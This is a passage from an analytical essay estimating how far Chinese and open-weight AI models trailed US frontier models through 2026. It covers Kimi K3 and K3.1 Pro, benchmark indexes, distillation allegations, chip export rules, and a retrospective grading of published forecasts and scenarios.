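The measured lag also depends on timing. CAISI and AISI compare release dates, so they measure the lag when a Chinese model has just come out and the lag is smallest. If a Chinese company releases a model that is four months behind and then nothing for six months, while American companies keep improving, the lag grows to ten months before it falls again. Epoch AI's daily averages include the months between releases, so they can show an average lag of seven months even if new Chinese models are only four or five months behind when they come out.

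Six to eight months is the most defensible estimate of China's lag in general capability in spring 2026. The three- and four-month figures are low in large part because of Epoch AI's generous rule, and they cover open models from any country.

### Was R1 a low point?

The gap on Arena between the best Chinese and American models was smallest with R1, at five points in February 2025, and was 39 points a year later. CAISI's chart also shows the gap widening. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) found no evidence in V4 that Chinese companies were closing the gap. It thought this was consistent with an American lead of about seven months that was possibly growing.

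Epoch AI's scores give a more complicated picture. They suggest that most of the narrowing came before R1:

- In May 2024, the best Chinese model had only just passed GPT-4, which was 14 months old.
- In December 2024, V3 scored slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was six months old.
- In January 2025, R1 passed o1-mini, which was four months old.
- In July 2025, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 passed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also about four months old.

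Chinese progress on the index then stalled. The main models that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released in the rest of 2025 all scored about 145, no better than Qwen3 in July, while the American frontier rose from 147 to 154. In December, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old. The next clear advance came in April 2026 with Kimi K2.6, which scored between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, putting it five to eight months behind.

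R1 therefore marked a low point in the gap, but Qwen3 did about as well six months later. The gap also did not return to its old size. Brand and Lambert put the gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index at roughly three to seven months ever since R1. A forecast that China was about to draw level would have been wrong by mid-2026, and so would a forecast that R1 was a fluke and a US lead of years would return.

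SemiAnalysis reads the record more favourably for open models. It divides recent AI into eras, each starting when a leading laboratory releases a new kind of model, and finds that open models match the first model of each era in half the time they took in the previous one. R1 fits this pattern, having matched o1-preview in four months. But by the time R1 came out, OpenAI had already replaced o1-preview with the stronger o1 and announced o3. Open models can therefore match each new kind of model faster than the last and still remain just as far behind the newest model.

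## Kimi K3 and the state of the gap in late 2026

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI, a Beijing company with roughly 300 employees, announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. A week earlier, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" (quoted in The Decoder's report on the launch). By the next day, Axios had declared America's commanding lead gone in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

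The reaction was much like that of January 2025, with people again asking whether the chip controls were working and whether American companies needed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. But DeepSeek had been very quick to copy a new kind of model, while Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, described K3 as the result of scaling up known methods. SemiAnalysis also thought K3 was more useful than R1, since it could do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. It wrote, with some exaggeration, that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work.

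Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had set (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

### Strong at coding, weaker at mathematics and hacking

Moonshot AI wrote in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Those models were then 37 and seven days old, respectively. K3 ranked third, behind the same two models, on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and second on a similar index from Vals AI. It ranked first on Arena's test of building web pages.

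The company also published K3's scores on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. None tested hacking, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics. Epoch AI soon tested K3 on FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, and K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

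K3 did worst at hacking. A week after the launch, the British and American testing bodies published their joint results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. In a full exploit, the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The other test was AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the American average on ExploitBench:

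| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

These are large differences in skill, but K3's backward-looking lag was probably no more than about five months. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released in February, and K3 was better than GLM-5.2. The differences were large because the American models had improved a great deal in the spring.

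The table also overstates what an attacker would lose by choosing K3. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models, although the network had no defenders and its builders had deliberately left a way in.

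The weakness lasted only until October, when Moonshot released an improved version, K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new model solved 81% of the tasks on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, up from K3's 33.3%. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the open release safer. A version trained with that material scored 90.5%, so removing it lowered the score by less than ten points, far less than the model had gained in the three months since K3.

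### From a few weeks to six months behind

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gave the shortest estimate of K3's lag. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he put the gap at a matter of weeks and thought K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind. Lambert thought the gap had shrunk from a disputed six to nine months to "say 3-5 months".

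scaling01 obtained both a short and a long estimate by using two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaling01 estimated K3's score at 155.5, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. That made K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or about six months if one compares the American and Chinese trend lines instead of individual models.

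Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Epoch AI's index gives more credit for success on hard benchmarks, where K3 was weaker. A business choosing a coding assistant has good reason to prefer the shorter estimate of the gap, from Artificial Analysis, but that estimate is a poor guide to which country could automate mathematical research first.

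The forward-looking lag was longer still. scaling01 measured it against Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had an estimated score of 161. Moonshot's scores had been rising by 13.8 points a year, so it would need nearly five months to close the 5.5-point gap. Mythos Preview was already more than three months old, so the total lag was about eight months. Fitted trend lines give lags of 8.6 months for Moonshot, 8.8 for Z.ai and 11 for the best Chinese models as a group.

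SemiAnalysis doubts that a single trend line is the right way to measure the gap, because developers replace their benchmarks as models improve. It instead compared open and closed models on the benchmarks of each era, and found that open models catch up in half the time they took in the previous era.

The halving is based on only three eras. R1 took a little over four months to match o1-preview, so if the pattern held, an open model should have matched the first agentic model in about two months. scaling01 and Lambert both date the agentic era from Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. DeepSeek's V4 Pro came out five months later and, on Clark's reading of AISI's tests, still had not quite matched Opus 4.5's hacking skills. Open models may have caught up faster at ordinary coding, which is closer to what SemiAnalysis tested.

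### The standings in December

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro to its customers on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 55. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, and the three-point gap between K3.1 Pro and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (58), was the smallest an open model had reached.

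The newest estimate of the gap is from 3 December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open model, Raschka took the day its weights came out and looked back to the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score:

| Open model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
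|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

R1 looks less exceptional in the table than it did at the time, since Meta's model had been closer to the frontier six months earlier. But Meta was catching up with the older kind of model, just before OpenAI moved on to reasoning models. The table also uses the date the weights were released. Moonshot's customers could use K3.1 Pro 12 days before its weights came out, so the lag was 52 days as a measure of Chinese ability.

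By 3 December the best open model's lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had released a better open model. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five days after K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's scale, 31 points more than K3.1 Pro's 337.

A lag of about three months is close to Mozilla's September estimate of four months for Chinese open models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, or about three months behind K3.1 Pro. More than a year after the White House called for leading American open models, Chinese companies still made the best ones.

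K3.1 Pro also suggests that scaling01's forecasts were too long. On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5 is only about a point below the estimate for Mythos Preview, and K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's scale. So a Chinese company roughly matched Mythos Preview within 6.5 months of its launch, compared with a forecast of 8.6 to 11 months. This comparison mixes two indexes, and K3.1 Pro might do less well on Epoch AI's, as K3 did.

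### How unreleased models change the figures

All these estimates count from release dates, and the choice of date can matter as much as the choice of index. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview as part of a special programme, Project Glasswing, and the first model of similar ability that Raschka counts as publicly available was Fable 5, in June. K3.1 Pro's delay in reaching that level therefore depends on what one counts as the American date:

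| American date | K3.1 Pro's delay |
|---|---|
| 24 February, when Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview | 7.9 months |
| 7 April, when Anthropic launched it | 6.5 months |
| 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 | 4.5 months |

The longest of these figures slightly overstates Moonshot's lag, because its staff must also have had K3.1 Pro before its customers did. If both countries' companies held their models back for the same length of time, the delays would cancel out. scaling01 thinks American companies test for safety more thoroughly, which could add another month to the true gap.

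The problem is more serious if companies hold back a whole generation of models. In July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 and were delaying their release because of legal uncertainty. scaling01 wrote that nobody would have been talking about China catching up if the companies had released them. That turned out to be wrong, at least on the Artificial Analysis index, where K3.1 Pro outscored both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in October. The suspicion about timing may still have been right. If Fable 5.1 was ready by mid-July, Moonshot took more than three months to match it, rather than 52 days.

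The public dates matter most to customers. The private dates matter more to a government that wants to know who will first have a dangerous capability, and to anyone who expects AI to speed up AI research, because a laboratory can use a model for its own research long before it sells access.

### What it costs to keep up

R1 was cheap partly because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and a small amount of it produced large gains. By 2026 companies were spending more on it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more computing for this later stage of training, spread over hundreds of kinds of task.

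Moonshot reports that K3 turned computing into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, its model from July 2025. One reason is that K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token. This gain is good but ordinary, as Pilz and Heim put the normal gain from better methods at about 2.8-fold a year and Amodei guessed fourfold. Moonshot probably also needed much more computing to stay close to the frontier.

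The best evidence about the cost of a whole programme comes from two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which had to disclose their research spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares them with OpenAI. Epoch had earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. Final runs also took less than half of the R&D computing budget at MiniMax and Z.ai.

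A follower should be able to skip some experiments, because it can see what worked for others. MiniMax did spend a larger share on final training runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai did not, and Epoch AI considers three companies too few to draw a conclusion from.

If final runs made up a tenth of DeepSeek's spending on research computing, as at OpenAI, the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 implies a total of about $59 million. The rule of thumb that Cottier applied to GPT-3 gives $18 million. The $59 million estimate is probably too high, since OpenAI's budget includes research for many other products, but both estimates put the programme's cost in the tens of millions, before salaries.

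The leading American laboratories have far larger budgets than their Chinese rivals. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion. Lambert wrote that Chinese laboratories had raised orders of magnitude less capital than American ones. He suggested that their money went so far because their researchers earn less, because until recently they had fewer customers to serve, which left more chips for training, and, most importantly, because catching up is cheaper than inventing what comes next.

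That last advantage should have a limit. Epoch AI argues that learning from the leaders is unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Even a follower who understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, by which time the leaders would have advanced further. K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 in less than two months, so Moonshot must have been developing much of it before Fable 5.1 came out. That counts against the idea that Chinese companies wait for an American release and then copy it.

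Moonshot rents computing power and prefers providers outside China, according to a Reuters report that Faisal (2026) summarises in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own either, according to its prospectus, which ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* cites. Renting spares a newcomer the hundreds of millions of dollars that DeepSeek spent on servers, but makes it dependent on foreign providers.

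The best Chinese models also no longer sell for a small fraction of American prices. R1 cost one twenty-seventh as much as o1 per output token. K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million output tokens, which Willison notes is half the price of Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Open weights still let other companies offer the model for less.

### The distillation charges

After K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls. Anthropic had already reported several times that it had traced distillation to Chinese laboratories.

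If Kratsios is right about Fable, K3 is a poor guide to what an independent follower would have to spend. Chris McGuire argued in a Council on Foreign Relations interview that distillation lets a company reproduce "a significant percentage of the AI training process" at almost no cost. He added that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. This is weak evidence of distillation, because a model can also learn the name from the many Claude-written texts on the web. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation for the OpenAI answers in V3's training data.

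Lambert thought that distillation from American models had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He based this on the quality of K3 and on a visit to Moonshot, where he found researchers working on many of the same problems as American researchers. Neither shows how much of the training data came from Claude, though both are reasons to respect Moonshot's engineers. K3's win over Fable 5 at building web pages doesn't show this either, because, as Lambert points out, a student model can outperform its teacher.

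Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3. That is enough time to collect its answers and use them in the last stage of training, which took only about 80 hours of computing for R1, but very little time to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. If Kratsios's charge is true, it could explain some of K3's polish, but hardly the underlying model. K3's developers might have been collecting answers from earlier versions of Claude for longer.

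The Decoder suggested that K3's poor hacking results supported the charge. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about hacking. But this doesn't explain K3's weakness on FrontierMath, because Claude answers mathematics questions freely. Moonshot also raised its hacking score from 33.3% to 81% within about three months, so it could teach the skill without Claude's public answers.

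The best evidence that distillation matters is Z.ai's delay of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If distillation contributed almost nothing, blocking it should not delay a model. This is one anonymous account of one company, but it suggests Lambert's view is somewhat too dismissive for the industry as a whole. Distillation probably saves Chinese companies time and money in the later stages of training, but it does not account for most of what they can do.

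### China commits to openness while Washington tightens access

In the week of K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that China's AI industry would stay committed to open source and to spreading the technology around the world. Lambert knew of no earlier public statement on open-source AI by a senior Chinese leader. Chinese companies had published their weights mostly because it won them users and feedback abroad. Days later Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed, announced that it would release the weights of Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

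Lambert took the timing to mean that the Chinese government saw little danger in models of K3's ability. The speech removed some of the doubt about whether China would keep its best models open once they neared the frontier. But it was not binding, and the government could change its mind if a Chinese model caused serious harm.

The popularity of these models had itself become a worry in Washington. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quoted Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, as saying that using frontier AI for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". Lambert quoted another Axios report that officials had considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access to them without a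 licence. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory about the threat from Chinese laboratories. The White House also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.

Restrictions of that kind would reduce demand in the United States but would not affect anyone elsewhere who had already downloaded a model. Lambert opposed broader bans, arguing that attackers abroad could still use the best Chinese models to probe American defences.

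A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires data centres outside China to get a licence before giving Chinese companies access to large amounts of computing on advanced American chips. Before that, companies such as Moonshot could use Nvidia's processors abroad without importing them. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. In that case, its next model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027. The rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027.

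A longer interval between releases increases the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last. If Moonshot's models are two months behind when they come out and it releases one every six months, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next release and averages five. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag grows from two months to fourteen and averages eight. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, which is quite possible on these numbers.

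But another Chinese company's release can close the gap while Moonshot waits. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that China's strength lies in having dozens of companies able to build competitive models. The argument works best for setbacks that affect one company at a time. A shortage of rented American chips would affect many of them at once, although not all. In June the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, which is good evidence of demand but does not show that Chinese chips can produce a rival to Fable 5.2.

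## How the forecasts and scenarios have fared

By December 2026 there were enough measurements to check many of the dated claims about the American lead, the cost of catching up and open models. Several are simple enough for a table:

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier, 2022: future frontier models will be at least as hard to replicate as GPT-3 | DeepSeek matched o1-preview in four months, against 7 to 23 months for GPT-3, but its computing probably cost tens of millions of dollars, against $6 million for Meta's copy | Right about cost, wrong about time |
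| Toner and colleagues, 2023: China trails by "years, not months" | A Chinese model passed GPT-4 14 months after its release | Too long |
| Schmidt, May 2024: America is two or three years ahead | The lag that month was about 14 months | Too long |
| Schmidt, November 2024: China has caught up or is "very close behind" | A month later, DeepSeek-V3 matched a six-month-old American model | Wrong about catching up, fair otherwise |
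| Amodei, January 2025: reasoning models will get harder to match | On Raschka's figures the delay fell from 130 days for R1 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind | Unclear |
| Allen, March 2025: America cannot expect to stay more than a year or two ahead | Later estimates run from a few weeks to 11 months | Right so far |

The estimates that put China years behind were based on people's impressions. Cottier had studied how long copying took and what it cost, but still did not foresee how much faster copying would become.

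### Aschenbrenner on open models

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that open source would "have a much harder time competing". This forecast is harder to grade because readers take it to mean either that open models would fade or that closed models would keep a lasting advantage.

In June 2026, two years after the essay came out, a reader graded eight of its predictions in a forum post. The reader rated three as on track, including the enormous growth in spending, four as still open or too early to grade, and only this one as wrong, because the best Chinese open models were three to six months behind the best closed models and far cheaper. Someone replied that open models were still a long way behind, and that investors would not be putting so much money into closed models unless they expected the advantage to last.

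The claim that open models would fade is wrong. They were about a year behind when Aschenbrenner wrote, and since R1 they have mostly been three to seven months behind.

The claim about a lasting advantage is partly right, since closed models have held first place on the broad indexes throughout. But each ability stays exclusive to them for only a few months, and Aschenbrenner's policy proposals depend on exclusivity. He wanted the United States to guard its model weights like state secrets to keep those abilities from rivals. If anyone can download a similar model half a year later, guarding the weights delays rivals by only half a year.

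Revenue and usage figures do not settle whether cheap open models will destroy the leading companies' profit margins, as some people feared. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, so customers clearly pay a great deal for the best closed models. But it also reported that Fireworks, which runs open models for other companies, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March.

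That fear depends on open models staying cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on its tests, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04, although DeepSeek V4 Pro cost only $0.04.

The forum reader promised to reopen the verdict if the gap exceeded 18 months for two model generations in a row. That test is very hard to meet. If open models had slipped from 12 months behind in 2024 to 17 months behind in 2028, Aschenbrenner would have been right that the gap was about to widen, but the verdict would still be "wrong". Comparing the gap with its size in 2024 would be fairer, and the forecast fails that test too.

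### *AI 2027* after its first year

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the things it could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, for example, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

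They did not grade their forecasts about China or open models. The closest forecast they did grade was about the gap between American companies. AI 2027 put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it, and they now think the top American companies are within about two months of each other.

This error matters for the China forecast, which relied on shares of the world's computing power. The formula that roughly reproduces the forecast that China would lag by three to six months can also be applied to US companies. OpenAI had between a third and two-thirds of Google's computing power, so the formula implies it should have been four to 11 months behind Google, but it was not. Google needs many of its chips for search and cloud customers, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a company with fewer chips can evidently stay closer to the leader than the formula implies.

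The authors also guessed, with wide uncertainty, that no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Training runs keep growing in the scenario, so if actual runs stopped growing for a year, developers trying to catch up had an easier target than the authors expected.

The forecast for China in *AI 2027* has done well. It put the leading Chinese company about six months behind in mid-2026, and estimates of the actual lag from that spring and summer ranged from about six weeks to eight months. The lag was briefly shorter than the forecast range after K3.1 Pro came out, but by December it was back to about three months.

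The route was different, though. In the scenario, the Chinese government starts merging its companies' efforts in mid-2026, and its spies steal an American model in February 2027. In reality, several Chinese companies each kept up on their own and published their models' weights, and President Xi endorsed open source in July 2026. The companies learned from published research, rented chips abroad and, if the American accusations are right, trained on American models' answers, so better security at OpenAI would have done little to stop R1.

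The theft might still happen, since its date has not arrived. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model. But a government that trusted the scenario because its number of months was right could put all its effort into protecting secrets and overlook how most of the capability spread.

*AI 2027* did worse on open models. Scott Alexander said it assumed a lead of one to two years over the best open model, at least twice the gap that most later measurements found. This weakens but does not refute Daniel Kokotajlo's reply to Andrew Dickson, which relied on a lag of a year. When research runs at ten times its normal speed, an open model three months behind still lacks two and a half years of normal progress in methods.

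The slower pace creates a different problem for the scenario's American lead. The authors' calculation, adjusted for slower growth in computing power and staff, puts the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They had earlier written that if the United States enforced its chip controls badly, its advantage would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. Superintelligence might therefore arrive close to when that advantage would run out, which the grading does not discuss.

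### The State of AI Report's own grades

In October 2024, the *State of AI Report* predicted that an open-source rival would beat o1 on reasoning tests. R1 fulfilled that prediction within three months. *The Calls We Got Right*, also from State of AI Report, ranks it as the hardest of the report's correct predictions.

R1 beat o1 by less than one percentage point on each of the three tests behind this verdict. Differences this small are weak evidence, and o1 was ahead on other tests. But it is reasonable to count the prediction as a success, because R1 was far better than o1-preview at competition mathematics, and OpenAI had not yet released the full o1 when the prediction appeared.

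The State of AI Report was more generous in two later grades. In October 2025 it predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones "on a major leaderboard". It recorded a hit because Kimi K3 came first on Arena's board for building web pages. But the report's earlier page on the same forecast had set a stricter standard: "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's broad index, so the prediction failed by that standard.

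The report also predicted that a major laboratory would return to open-sourcing frontier models "to win over the current US administration". It graded this prediction as correct because Poolside and Nvidia had released open models and Reflection had promised to. None of the three was among the leading developers of frontier models, and the grading gives no evidence that they acted to please the government.

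These were the only two hits among the ten predictions from 2025, and a stricter judge could have counted neither. State of AI Report (2026) acknowledges that its grades are self-assigned and involve judgement. It also publishes a reason for every verdict, which lets readers see that these two are doubtful.

### The numerical forecasts of 2026

On 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the forecasting team Sentinel estimated when an open model would match it. Sempere (2026) reported an average date of 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028. The average implies a lag of just over eight months, close to the lag CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro a few weeks later.

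The question did not define "Mythos-level", so the answer depends on which ability is tested. K3.1 Pro scored higher on Raschka's scale than Claude Fable 5, a public model with about the same general capability as Mythos Preview. By that standard, an open model reached Mythos level on 4 November, 41 days before the forecast's average date, and the forecast was very good.

But people worried about Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and it is still unclear whether Chinese models have matched that. K3 had done badly in the British and American hacking tests, and K3.1 Pro's much better score came from Moonshot's own test. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) also reported in November that new results from Artificial Analysis suggested Chinese open models might be weaker than previously estimated.

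Sentinel later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Fable, defined as a score of at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by March 2027. K3.1 Pro may fall just short. In July, scaling01 estimated K3's score at 155.5. A successor released three months later would score about 159 if it improved at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier. Another good Chinese release before March would probably be enough, but the new limits on rented chips make such a release less certain.

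Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, made the forecast that is easiest to check. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and extending that trend in a straight line put the lag at zero around 3 December 2026.

On 3 December the best open model was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported the next day that K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the index Dborin had used, up from three in October. Amazon released an open model, Ergo, that week, but it was nearly six months behind.

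Dborin did not believe the date. He repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks and found an average lag of just under five months, which had hardly changed. In coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most other benchmarks they had fallen slightly further behind. Most of the apparent convergence therefore came from coding. A forecast that the average lag would stay the same would have been much more accurate than the one in the title.

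Extending a line to zero was also risky for a simpler reason. A follower can go from 12 months behind to three by learning from the leader. To go from three months to none, it has to match a leader that may release something better within weeks, and by then there is much less left to copy. (Changes to the index itself cause further trouble. According to Globaïa's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, a revision in September lowered almost every score by about six points, so a score from June cannot be compared with one from December.)

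FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, gave a 13% chance that an open model would rank first on a major overall leaderboard for at least a quarter of the days in 2027. It gave a 35–45% chance that an open model would reach first place at all, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance of staying there long enough after reaching it. That implied chance may be too high, because the model would need 91 days alone at the top, with ties counting as half-days, and the median lead lasts only about seven weeks.

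FutureSearch named GLM-5.2 as the best open model, so its forecast evidently predates Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro's near miss in October is a reason to raise the chance of a brief lead, but not by much, because the gap was larger in December. Nobody can resolve the forecast until well into 2027.

### Why similar questions got different answers

A reader asked Sentinel why it had expected an open Mythos-level model by December but then gave only a 73% chance of a Chinese Fable-level model by March. Sempere answered that the two forecasts seemed consistent. The reader worked out part of the reason, which is that an event has roughly a 50% chance of happening by its average forecast date, so the chance by a later date should be higher.

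If the chance was 50% by 15 December and 95% by 29 May 2028, a smooth curve between those dates gives a rough estimate of 60–70% by March 2027. The later forecast of 73% is only slightly higher.

The other forecasts differ more because they ask about different things:

| Forecast | Which models count | What they have to do | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, April | Open models from any country | Match a fixed model, Mythos Preview | 15 December 2026 on average |
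| Sentinel, later | Chinese models, open or closed | Reach a fixed score of 160 | 73% by March 2027 |
| Dborin | Open models from any country | Draw level with the newest closed model | 3 December 2026 |
| FutureSearch | Open models from any country | Beat every closed model and stay ahead for 91 days | 13% in 2027 |

Matching Mythos Preview gets easier every month because it is a fixed target, but to lead, an open model must beat the newest closed model, which keeps improving. Someone could therefore be nearly certain that an open model will match Mythos Preview and still think it very unlikely that one will lead for three months.

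Sempere had also begun to wonder whether China could get enough chips. Chinese companies would reach the target if existing trends continued, but a shortage could break the trend. That possibility is a reason for a wide range as well as a lower probability. Sentinel explains that the ranges beside its probabilities run from the lowest to the highest individual forecaster's estimate. The "65% to 80%" beside the 73% therefore shows how much its forecasters disagreed, and should not be read as a confidence interval.

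### Scenarios that turn on openness

Open models play almost no part in *AI 2027*. By contrast, the staff of the newsletter ChinaTalk made openness the point at which their scenarios divide. A few days after Kimi K3's launch they described what might happen when a Chinese company builds a model as dangerous as Mythos. They explained the three possibilities in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*:

- **Let It Rip.** The company publishes the weights as usual, because no official system exists to notice that this model is different.
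- **China's Glasswing.** Someone raises the alarm in advance. The company tests the model and brings in ministries and other firms before it releases anything.
- **Black Box.** The government keeps the full model for itself, partly nationalises the company and lets it release only a weakened version.

Black Box is the scenario closest to *AI 2027*. Jordan Schneider, Lily Ottinger and Aqib Zakaria each gave it a 15% chance. Schneider also asked several AI models about the scenarios, and got 30% for Black Box from DeepSeek's model and 45% from Kimi, but chatbots have no inside information about what Beijing will do.

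Zakaria objected to Black Box on the practical ground that he did not think China's regulators tested models for hacking skills. Moonshot would therefore have to warn them, and they would have to believe the warning and then reverse the policy Xi had just announced. Irene Zhang, who wrote the scenario, suspected that officials were in closer contact with the laboratories than the written rules suggest. She also pointed out that China has many laboratories, so the government could take over one company's best model and leave the others to compete abroad. It would therefore lose less through secrecy than people assume.

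Ottinger had visited Chinese laboratories and had the impression that they would make their models exactly as safe as the law required, because they were short of computing power. If so, Let It Rip is the most likely path. The group disagreed about how bad that would be. Running a model of K3's size takes about a dozen chips and perhaps a couple of million dollars, which a criminal gang could afford but a teenager could not.

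The release of K3.1 Pro partly tested the three scenarios. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, then published the weights as usual. This mostly matches the Let It Rip scenario, but none of the three scenarios includes a company taking such a precaution on its own. The release is weak evidence about what will happen with a more dangerous model, because Schneider considered Kimi "still pre-Mythos" in July and nobody has shown that K3.1 Pro is past that stage.

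### Who changed their minds

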